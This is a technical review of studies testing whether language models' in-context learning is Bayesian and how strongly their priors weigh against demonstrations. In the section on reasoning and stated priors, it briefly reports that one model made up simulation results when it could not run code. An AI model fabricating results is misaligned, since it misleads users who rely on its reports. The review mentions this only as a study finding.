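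Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Falck, Wang and Holmes turned this into a test of language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their version applies to cases whose order carries no information:

p(zₙ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ | z₁, …, zₙ)

The left side is the model's prediction for the next case. For the right side, the model repeatedly generates the cases in between and predicts the one after them, and these predictions are averaged. In the paper's example, a drug company has results from 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. It should not matter whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

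Any Bayesian learner that ignores the order of its observations passes this test, even one with a very odd prior. For example, a model might give heads a 60% probability and then repeat its first generated toss forever. Its predicted probability of heads would become 100% in 60% of runs and 0% in the others, so the average would still be 60%.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, all of which are now old. They compared each model's drift with the range a Bayesian program produced on the same data.

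| Data | Cases in the prompt | Cases generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed at two of three rates |
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | All the models tested failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other settings |
| Patients' symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

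The failures on long sequences are the least informative, because the chance of an error grows with length. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues mostly kept their sequences short for this reason. The failures on shorter sequences are harder to explain this way, and the researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They used artificial data, though, so the size of any drift on a task like emotion labelling is unknown.

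### Predictable changes of mind

For *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues applied the same principle to real questions. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o then read each reasoning step and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted a line to the changes between steps:

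change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × current belief

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian's score should be about zero, because the current belief should not predict the direction of the next change. If the slope is 0.1 and beliefs at 50% do not change on average, a belief of 80% tends to rise to 83% in one step, and a belief of 20% tends to fall to 17%.

When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive slopes. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and about 0.10 for ChangeMyView. The paper gives 0.086 for conference papers, but the listed slopes average 0.057 and match the paper's figure only if their minus signs are dropped. All three negative slopes came from a prompt that told the models to stick to their initial view, the opposite of the expected effect. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions,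 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain the positive slopes, because a belief scored too high by chance will tend to score lower at the next step, which lowers the slope. But a positive slope could come from caution instead of stubbornness. A model that starts at 60% on questions where it has good grounds for 80% will also move predictably away from the middle as it reasons.

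That kind of movement should improve the model's forecasts, but forecasts were less accurate in set-ups with scores further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, the models did worse than if they had always answered 50%. He et al. could not show the same link for conference papers. They studied only how models reason, not how models respond to new evidence, so their results don't directly show what effect demonstrations would have.

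### Too little movement

Bayes' rule predicts the size of a change in belief as well as its average direction. For two possible answers, it can be written as

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) measures both sides of the theorem in base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. One item compares the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence about preferring social observers. The likelihood ratio comes from measuring how probable that sentence is after each author's name.

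Across 6,460 such comparisons, the expected and observed changes were positively correlated in every model. The correlation rose closely with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5. But every model updated less than a perfect Bayesian would. The slope of observed against expected changes would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, but it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 among the models listed in the paper. The shortfall was larger when the evidence was an improbable sentence, so some of it may come from the method.

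Slow updating is easy to mistake for a strong prior. In the earlier example of two labelling conventions, a Bayesian that started at 9 to 1 reached even odds after two demonstrations. A model that started at the same odds but had a slope of 0.5 would need four, and a researcher who assumed full updating would conclude that the model had started at 81 to 1.

Other studies have found similar mismatches between priors, evidence and posteriors. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models reported posteriors that were consistently lower than their own stated priors and likelihoods implied. According to *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025), models update so badly that their posteriors are often worse than their priors, despite using extra information.

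Even correct Bayesian updating wouldn't necessarily improve a model's predictions, because the result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the task.

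### Recovering a prior by feeding answers back

Iterated in-context learning is designed to recover the prior itself. Psychologists had used the idea on people before Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To study beliefs about lifespans, they told the model a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. If the model answered 80, a program picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and put it in a fresh prompt. They repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains, at temperature 1.

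The method works if the model draws each answer at random from its posterior. Here the answer, h, is a lifespan, and the data, d, is an age. Suppose the answers across all the chains already follow the prior, p(h).

1. The program draws an age for each answer from p(d | h), so the pairs follow p(d | h)p(h), which is p(d, h).
2. The ages in those pairs, taken alone, follow p(d).
3. The model draws a new answer h′ for each age from p(h′ | d), so the new answers follow Σ p(h′ | d)p(d), which is p(h′).

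The new answers have the same distribution as the old ones, so once the chains reach the prior they stay there. Chains that start elsewhere move towards it, as long as any answer can eventually lead to any other.

An example with two coins shows how much the result depends on random drawing. One coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the model's prior gives the first an 80% probability. In each round, a program tosses whichever coin the model named last, and the model sees the result and names a coin again. After heads, its posterior for the first coin is 92%, and after tails it is 57%. Every chain starts with the second coin, and the table gives the share of chains that name the first coin.

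| How the model answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from its posterior | 66% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Names the coin with the higher posterior | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Names the coin that best fits the toss | 25% | 38% | 44% | 50% |

Only random sampling recovers the 80% prior. The program also has to produce data the way the model assumes. If the model assigns a higher probability to questions about old men than to questions about young men, sampling ages evenly will distort the result.

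The beliefs recovered from GPT-4 mostly resembled those recovered from people in earlier experiments, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye, using published graphs. For everyday quantities such as film lengths and baking times, the most common answers matched. GPT-4's beliefs about how long pharaohs reigned were more realistic than people's. The method also produced median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a Mars colony.

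For beliefs about cause and effect, the recovered prior was used to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch genes on, its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, but a flat prior, which assumes no particular belief, did nearly as well at 0.85. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlation was 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the flat prior, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered prior therefore has some predictive value, but not much more than the flat prior.

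### A false prior about coins

The strangest result came from an experiment in which GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten coin tosses and predicted the number of heads in another 100. Its prediction set the coin's bias for the next ten tosses, and the process repeated. The predictions ended up near 0% or 100% heads, consistent with a prior that most coins always land the same way up.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model only scales up what it sees, so that seven heads in ten becomes 70 in 100. The next ten tosses will contain seven heads on average but might contain six or nine, and the model will scale up that number in turn. The count changes randomly until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. Because the average count stays constant, a chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at ten and a 30% chance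 of ending at zero. The procedure alone therefore produces what looks like a belief that coins almost always land on the same side.

A real prior would not depend on where the chain starts, so Cui and Yu varied the starting count. GPT-4o mini's final answers changed with the starting count almost exactly as this explanation predicts, even at temperature 1. Two Claude 3 models settled around 50% heads regardless of the starting count, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on low values. In the lifespan task, all the models reached a consistent distribution.

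This check can miss a false prior. GPT-4o ended at 100% heads from every starting point because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at 100%. Cui and Yu attribute this result to the procedure rather than to a belief about coins. They did not test the original GPT-4, so it is unclear which explanation applies to that model's result.

### Reasoning and stated priors

Newer models can often calculate a Bayesian update correctly if they can work through it before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this in two games. In 20 Questions, a model narrows down an animal from yes-or-no answers. In ProteinWorld, it identifies one of eight invented kinds of protein from up to six experiments, and the prompt gives it a prior and all the probabilities it needs.

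When five open models, including Phi-4 and Gemma 4 31B, answered without reasoning first, they all put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than a Bayesian program did by the end of both games. Three of the models could also reason before answering. When they did, their answers in ProteinWorld were close to the exact posterior however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program. In 20 Questions, Gemma's updates remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

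A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but made up the results when it couldn't run code. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule, but they provide little evidence about the priors that models bring from training. ProteinWorld supplies the prior in numbers, and the scoring method in 20 Questions treats all the animals under consideration as equally likely at the start. A model could do both tasks perfectly without having a stable prior for how often annotators use the label "surprise".

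Another test by Filbry and colleagues is more relevant to task priors. They checked models' answers to 30 sets of related forecasting questions for Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. For example, if a model gives one outcome 60% and the only alternative 50%, someone can sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.10, and the bets will pay back exactly 1. When three models answered each question in a separate chat, the failure rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and probability rule. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B when they answered related questions in the same chat.

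The models have evidently learned the rules of probability and can follow them when the prompt includes their earlier answers. But experiments on priors nearly always put the zero-shot and few-shot questions in separate prompts, and the models were incoherent when questions were separated this way.

### Answering until the answers settle

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the same question many times in a row, with each model's earlier answers kept in its context. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the accumulated answers give the model information about its own uncertainty.

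They also tried two ways to reduce the drift. The first was to ask the question in the normal way a few times and put those answers in the prompt as "seeds". The second was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. The table gives Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, and the Brier score is the squared error of its probabilities. Lower is better for both.

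| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it can't access immediately. The second row makes that hard to accept, because without seeds the model settled on answers that were right only half the time, although it got 78% right when asked normally. The instruction to keep answering seems to have changed the belief, and the model then answered consistently with the changed belief. The third row shows that less drift doesn't guarantee better calibration, as the researchers acknowledge.

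### Training a model to be Bayesian

Training can bring a model much closer to Bayesian behaviour on a particular task. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then receives the user's preferred choice. It must infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

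One experiment compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had no training on the task, one was trained on users' true choices, and one was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant also has to infer the user's preferences. The version without task training agreed with the Bayesian assistant about as often as chance, one time in three. Training on true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. True choices were presumably less effective because they include some that nobody could have predicted from the evidence so far.

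The researchers also looked for beliefs inside the networks by training simple linear readouts, called probes, to recover the Bayesian assistant's prior and posterior from each layer. The probes worked from about layer 15 of 42 in both trained models and were more accurate in the one with Bayesian training. They did not work in the untrained model. Copying the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs into the model trained on true choices made its recommendations more Bayesian, though still less so than the Bayesian-trained model's. The two trained models therefore differed both in their beliefs and in how those beliefs affected their recommendations.

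This is the best evidence here that a language model can contain something like a prior and act on it. But fine-tuning created that prior for one narrow task, and the researchers knew what to look for. The model's failure without fine-tuning suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such a prior.

### What a violation means for prior strength

If a model's predictions are inconsistent with one another, the model may have no single prior whose strength can be measured. A result such as "this prior has as much influence as ten demonstrations" then applies only to the prompt format and the method of collecting answers that produced it. The result is still useful to someone who uses that format, but it is misleading when a study compares models that needed different formats or treats the number as a fixed property of the model.

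Treating a model as Bayesian is a reasonable approximation when the violations are small, for example if imagined cases shift a prediction by one point and real demonstrations shift it by thirty. The tests would therefore be more useful to people measuring priors if they reported the size of both shifts, and not just whether a model passed.

A stricter check is to estimate the same prior's strength in two ways. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, used small networks trained on artificial data, so they knew what the prior should be. They had a network generate long sequences of zeros and ones from an empty prompt and recorded the share of ones in each. The distribution of those shares closely matched the prior used to generate the training data.

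The same idea would distinguish Beta(7, 3) from Beta(70, 30), which both predict 70%. Across long generated sequences, the share of ones would vary with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points under the first belief and 5 under the second. Contrary demonstrations should move the first belief much further than the second. If a large model's generated sequences matched one of these beliefs and its response to contrary demonstrations matched the other, no single effective sample size would describe its prior.

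## Counting the strength of a prior in demonstrations

The most useful measure of a prior's strength for someone writing a prompt would be a number of demonstrations, such as ten or two hundred. Estimating that number requires a learning curve, which tracks a model's predictions as the prompt gets longer. One point on the curve is not enough, because slow updating can look like a strong prior.

### From a learning curve to a count

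Log odds make the arithmetic simple because evidence adds up in these units. If a model gives an answer the probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50% is 0 and odds of 1 to 99 are about −4.6. If the model starts at odds of 1 to 99 and each demonstration adds 0.5, the log odds after N demonstrations are −4.6 + 0.5N, which reaches zero at N = 9.2. The model's answer therefore changes after about nine demonstrations.

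Later demonstrations may add less than earlier ones, for example because they repeat what the model has already picked up. A more general curve allows for this:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, γ is what the first demonstration adds, and α sets how quickly later contributions shrink. With α = 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of the count. The first demonstration still adds 0.5, but the hundredth adds only 0.025, and the answer changes after about 84 instead of nine. In general, the crossing point is

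N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

so the count is very sensitive to α. For the same prior and the same first demonstration, it is 19 when α is 0.25 and 256 when α is 0.6.

Very different models can have the same crossing point. These three invented models all change their answer at 84 demonstrations. The last four columns give the probability of the demonstrated answer.

| Prior log odds | Evidence after N demonstrations | N = 0 | N = 21 | N = 84 | N = 168 |
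|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.5√N | 1% | 9% | 50% | 87% |
| −4.6 | 0.055N | 1% | 3% | 50% | 99% |
| −42 | 0.5N | about 0% | about 0% | 50% | about 100% |

The first two models have the same prior but learn differently. The third has a much stronger prior but learns quickly. A researcher who records only final answers would see the same results for all three, and would need to measure probabilities at several prompt lengths to tell them apart.

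The zero-shot probability reflects both b and the effect of the instruction. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) models an instruction shared by the whole prompt as a fixed amount of evidence, while the evidence from demonstrations keeps growing. On a log-odds curve, that fixed amount can't be distinguished from part of the prior.

The distinction between a strong prior and slow learning also depends on what the model is trying to learn. The curve above describes a choice between two known mappings, where a strong prior means extreme starting odds. When the model is instead estimating a rate, as in the earlier beta example, a strong prior makes its estimate move slowly. Ten contrary cases in that example lowered the log odds by 1.47 for Beta(7, 3) but by only 0.29 for Beta(70, 30).

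### Curves fitted to language models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the general curve to real answers in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In one test, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the labels exchanged in the demonstrations. The researchers tracked the probability of the flipped label. They also used activation steering, which pushes the network's internal state in a chosen direction, in this case from the normal labelling towards the flipped one. With m as the strength of the push, the full curve is

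log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The researchers treat steering as a change to the prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount at every prompt length. Steering helps with the problem in the table because it shows the model learning from the same demonstrations with different priors.

The fitted curve's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's answers at held-out steering strengths. The data used for fitting included every number of demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that a curve fitted to short prompts can predict answers on long ones. The crossing point could also be wrong despite the high correlation, which mainly reflects whether the curve rises and falls in the right places. Another drawback of the crossing point is that, with three labels, the flipped label could become the model's top answer at a probability of 40%, well before its log odds reach zero.

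Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a curve with separate terms for the prior and the speed of learning. In its simplest form there is one demonstrated task and one alternative:

p(next example) = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

The prior probabilities of the tasks are ρ₁ and ρ₂, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each task gives to an example. K is the number of full Bayesian updates that one demonstration is worth. It follows that the log odds of the demonstrated task are

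ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + Kn ln(P₁/P₂)

Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 1% and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while the alternative gives it 0.3. The zero-shot probability of the right answer is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 31%. Using that figure as an estimate of the task's prior would overstate the prior by a factor of about thirty.

Arora and colleagues first tested the curve on small networks they trained on artificial documents like those of Xie and colleagues, drawn equally from five sources. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks on one source, the fitted prior moved abruptly towards it, though larger networks needed more fine-tuning. Both results suggest that the prior term measures something real. But the fitted priors moved closer to equal when the examples in the prompt were longer,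 although the training data had not changed, so part of the fitted prior must come from the examples.

A good fit to the data doesn't show that a model is Bayesian either. Three other curves, which have no term for a prior, described the artificial data about as well. The Bayesian curve was better at prediction. After being fitted to the first 5% of the data, it had an average error on the rest of 4.9% of the mean, against 6.2% for the next best curve. Across seven tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of all four curves were between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most of the differences were not significant. A researcher could therefore report a precise-looking prior for a model even though a curve with no term for a prior fits its answers equally well.

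### Coin flips and forgetting

Coin flips avoid some of these problems because researchers can calculate the correct prediction after every flip. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models that are now several generations old. They first measured each model's prior by asking about a coin flip in 50 different ways, and every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, almost regardless of the stated bias. The tuned models followed the stated bias somewhat better, especially for coins that always landed the same way.

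Showing a model actual coin flips worked better than giving it statements about the coin. Three flips in the prompt greatly improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's probabilities. Size made little difference among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but the largest model was generally worse at using the flips.

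Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through a sequence of 100 flips, from 75% heads to 25%. Ordinary Bayesian updating counts every flip equally and adapts slowly to such a change. The models adapted faster, as if older flips counted for less. To describe this, the researchers multiplied both beta parameters by a discount γ (unrelated to the γ in the learning curve) before adding each new flip:

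a ← γa + 1 if heads, b ← γb + 1 if tails

The other parameter is only discounted. With γ below 1, the total weight of past flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The prior also fades, which greatly reduces its apparent strength. The table applies the published discounts to the Beta(70, 30) belief. Without forgetting, that belief takes 41 contrary cases to fall below 50%.

| Model | Discount γ | Most flips that past evidence can be worth | Contrary flips needed |
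|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 1 | no limit | 41 |
| Mistral 7B (tuned) | 0.91 | 11.2 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.88 | 8.4 | 14 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.69 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B (base) | 0.49 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 0.47 | 1.9 | 5 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B (tuned) | 0.31 | 1.4 | 3 |

The same prior could therefore appear to be worth anything from 3 to 41 flips. At the lowest discount factor, the latest flip makes up 69% of the prediction, which is hard to distinguish from the copying of recent answers that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. Gupta and colleagues write that tuned models generally forget faster, but they compare only three pairs of models, and the tuned Mistral 7B forgets more slowly.

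Forgetting would have the opposite effect if the prior did not fade. A belief stored in a network's weights is available at every step, so it may keep its full influence while old demonstrations lose theirs. Suppose the prior stays at −4.6, each new demonstration adds 0.5, and the contribution of each earlier one is multiplied by 0.88 at every step. The demonstrations' total can't exceed 0.5/(1 − 0.88), or about 4.2, which is too small to outweigh the prior, so the answer never changes, however long the prompt. The coin studies assume that the prior fades, which may be reasonable for coins but is unproven for a labelling task.

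Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found similar forgetting with other kinds of data. They used a die whose favoured face changed after 50 rolls and a bell curve whose mean moved from 2 to −2. The best-fitting discount was below 1 for base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and lower in the tuned versions. They conclude that the models update in a principled way, because the gap between each model and its fitted curve was typically under 13% of the total error. But the rest of that total is the gap between the fitted curve and the truth, which is bound to be large just after a sudden change and so makes the percentage smaller. Both studies also included a change in every sequence. Discounting old data is sensible when the source changes, so a model might discount less when all its demonstrations come from the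 same annotators.

With a coin whose bias doesn't change, the results depend on model size. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, as one would expect from a strong prior. The larger ones often moved further towards 0% or 100% than the evidence supported. This overshoot may come from the prompt rather than from their beliefs, because the prompt asked them to predict the next flip by choosing heads or tails. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best choice is always heads, so a model could believe 75% and still put nearly all its probability on heads.

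Putting all the flips in one prompt visibly changed the smaller models' curves, so their apparent prior depended partly on how the flips were presented. Samanta and colleagues also note that the probability a model assigns to the next flip can't measure how strong its belief about the coin is, because it gives only the belief's average and not its spread.

### What a stated prior is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, avoid estimating a prior's parameters and measure its effect on accuracy instead. They study information that a prompt states in words, which they call a description. The method is to measure a model's average error with the description and n demonstrations, then remove the description and find the number of demonstrations, n*, that gives the same error. The description's effective sample size is

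ESS = n* − n

If a description and two demonstrations work as well as twelve demonstrations alone, the description is worth ten.

The test for language models was to continue a list of numbers. The numbers in each list vary around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60, which the prompt states. A description adds that the mean itself comes from a bell curve, for example one centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. The best prediction is a weighted average of the stated centre m and the average ȳ of the n listed numbers:

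prediction = (cm + nȳ) / (c + n), where c = (60 / stated standard deviation)²

With a stated standard deviation of 10, c is 36. If the list contains 548 and 431, which average 489.5, the best prediction is (36 × 510 + 2 × 489.5)/38, or 508.9. With a stated standard deviation of 30, c is 4 and the best prediction is 503.2.

The expected squared error of this prediction is 3,600/(36 + n) with the more precise description and 3,600/n without any description. The description therefore has the same effect as 36 extra numbers. Nguyen and colleagues estimated this value from 200 tasks, using prompts with one, two and four numbers and taking the median. By that method, the Bayesian predictor scored 34.6, close to the exact value of 36.

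The tests covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 only with reasoning.

| Description | Bayesian value | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 10 | 34.6 | All five below a third of this | GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B match it |
| Same centre, but the prompt states 30 | 13.7 | | The same three score 11 to 14 |
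| Standard deviation of 10, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 5.0 | GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 score about 1 | GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 match it, Haiku 5.5 reaches about two thirds |

The second row is a control, because a precise description also has a more accurate centre and a model could do well just by copying that centre. When the prompt understated the precision, the three models relied on the description less, so they were using the stated precision.

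Reasoning did not help every model equally. Qwen3.5 9B was nearly as accurate as the Bayesian predictor, but gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes, and Haiku 5.5 did poorly when the list had only one number. The open models' runs with and without reasoning also differed in software and other settings. Opus 4.6's runs differed only in reasoning, and it had the same shortfall when it did not reason. Filbry and colleagues also found that models updated much better when they could reason first. The improvement suggests that the models without reasoning had the information they needed but could not weigh it correctly in a single step.

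The drop from 34.6 to 5.0 is large because wrong descriptions, though rare, lead to very large errors. Trusting the description gives a squared error of about 100 when it is right and about 20,000 when it is wrong, since a wrong description's stated centre has nothing to do with the true mean. With a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is about 2,100, no better than the error from two numbers without a description. Most of the remaining value comes from checking the description against the list. A predictor that always gave the description a 90% chance of being right, whatever the list contained, would have an effective sample size of only 0.3.

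A prior's value can also change as demonstrations accumulate. One of the paper's calculations uses a regression task with five unknown coefficients. When the prompt has no demonstrations, a very precise description that is right 90% of the time and a vague description that is always right are each worth 4.7 demonstrations, so they would score the same on a zero-shot test. After 100 demonstrations, the precise description is worth 83.5 demonstrations and the vague one 0.45, because by then the demonstrations usually show whether the precise description applies.

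These values all measure how well a model uses a prior stated in a sentence of the prompt. They don't measure what the model learned in training about lists of numbers, much less about emotions. One experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring a learned prior. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on prompts in which one description in ten was wrong. When every description in the test was right, the networks still gave them a weight of only about 0.88 and obtained 60% of the possible value. The networks had learned in training to give descriptions less than full weight, so deleting a sentence from the prompt would not remove this tendency.

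### Two problems with the count

Effective sample size depends on how well a model learns without the prior. In the number task, the more precise description and one number give a squared error of about 97. A Bayesian predictor without the description needs 37 numbers to match that, so the description is worth 36 numbers. If a model learned half as fast from the numbers, with an error of 7,200/n, it would need 74, and the same description would be worth 73. In the extreme case of Qwen3.5 9B, the error without a description stopped falling after about 32 numbers and never got as low as the error with a description, so its effective sample size was undefined. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also report each model's error.

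The wording of a stated prior matters too. For Gemma 4 12B without reasoning, the weight on the least precise description rose from 0.34 to 1.00 when the researchers replaced the formal statement with any of three looser ones, such as a centre followed by "give or take".

The second problem is that "worth ten demonstrations" can mean that the prior saves ten demonstrations or that it takes ten to overcome it. These are very different when the prior is wrong. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) used language models to suggest priors for statistical problems, then counted how many observations an ordinary statistical model needed to predict better than the suggested prior. In many cases the prior conflicted with the data, and the count fell to two, the minimum the method allows. This measure gives a confident but wrong prior almost no strength, even though it could take many flipped-label demonstrations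 to overcome. For example, a Beta(70, 30) belief about a rate that is really 20% would be useless for prediction but would still carry as much weight as 100 past cases.

### A baseline for a prior learned in training

A researcher can find the value of a stated prior by comparing a model's learning curves with and without the statement. Researchers can't delete a prior that the model learned in training, but they may be able to keep the prompt from triggering it.

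In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much prior knowledge improves numerical predictions when a model has few or many examples. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rows from 20 scientific datasets, with and without the variable names. With the names, a model can use its prior knowledge of, say, concrete beams. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The names raised the median R² from about 0.00 to 0.35 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100.

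The paper doesn't give an effective sample size for the names, but its median R² scores allow rough bounds. The names alone scored −0.34, worse than five examples without names, so they were worth fewer than five examples. Fifty examples with names scored 0.849, while 100 without names scored about 0.825, so at fifty examples the names were worth more than fifty additional examples. This growth is plausible because names can show which inputs matter and in which direction, but examples have to supply the scale. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern for descriptions that cover only part of a task. The second bound is fragile because both curves are nearly flat there, so a small change in R² corresponds to many examples.

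Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model follows the input names or the examples when the two conflict. They wrote 25 tasks based on known formulas with two inputs, such as the width and depth of a beam. In every example, the two inputs had equal values, so only their names showed which was which. For 12 of these tasks, they then replaced some examples with ones in which the inputs had swapped roles. A score of +1 means the predictions follow the names, and −1 means they follow the swapped roles.

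| | No contrary examples | All five contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 0 | −0.86 |
| Real names | 0.89 | −0.24 |

The prior's share of the prediction ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. With 20 examples, the share declined towards zero as more of them contradicted the names. A Bayesian curve fitted to prompts with up to five contrary examples predicted this decline, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.997 for the four models other than DeepSeek-V3.2. Unlike the flipped-label fit, this curve was tested on counts not used to fit it. However, each correlation comes from only four counts, and almost any falling curve would correlate well with them.

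The same approach could work for labelling tasks, with neutral labels in place of neutral names. A researcher would measure accuracy at several prompt lengths with natural, neutral and flipped labels, counting an answer as correct if it follows the labelling in that prompt's demonstrations. These are invented results for a task with two labels.

| Demonstrations | Natural labels | Neutral labels | Flipped labels |
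|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 55% | 12% |
| 8 | 90% | 72% | 30% |
| 32 | 92% | 88% | 72% |
| 64 | 92% | 91% | 88% |

Two demonstrations with natural labels do as well as 32 with neutral ones, so the prior saves 30 demonstrations. It takes 32 flipped demonstrations to match eight neutral ones, so overcoming the prior requires 24 more. Reporting both numbers would distinguish the two meanings of "worth". Some curves will not reach the required accuracy within the longest prompt, and their result can only be reported as "more than" the largest number tested. Other curves may only just pass 50%. With eight flipped demonstrations in the study by Krishna Kumar, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped labels in 51.6% of its answers on IMDB film reviews, so a slightly different sample could have moved the crossing point beyond eight.

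Neutral labels would also introduce errors in both directions. They leave part of the prior in place, which makes the baseline too good and the prior look too weak. They also make the prior look too strong, because the model has to learn what each symbol stands for before it can learn how the annotators use it. In the emotion task, a model that sees "K" on a few tweets must learn that K means surprise and then that these annotators rarely choose it. The saving of 30 demonstrations would include the demonstrations needed to learn both, although only the second concerns the model's belief about the annotators.

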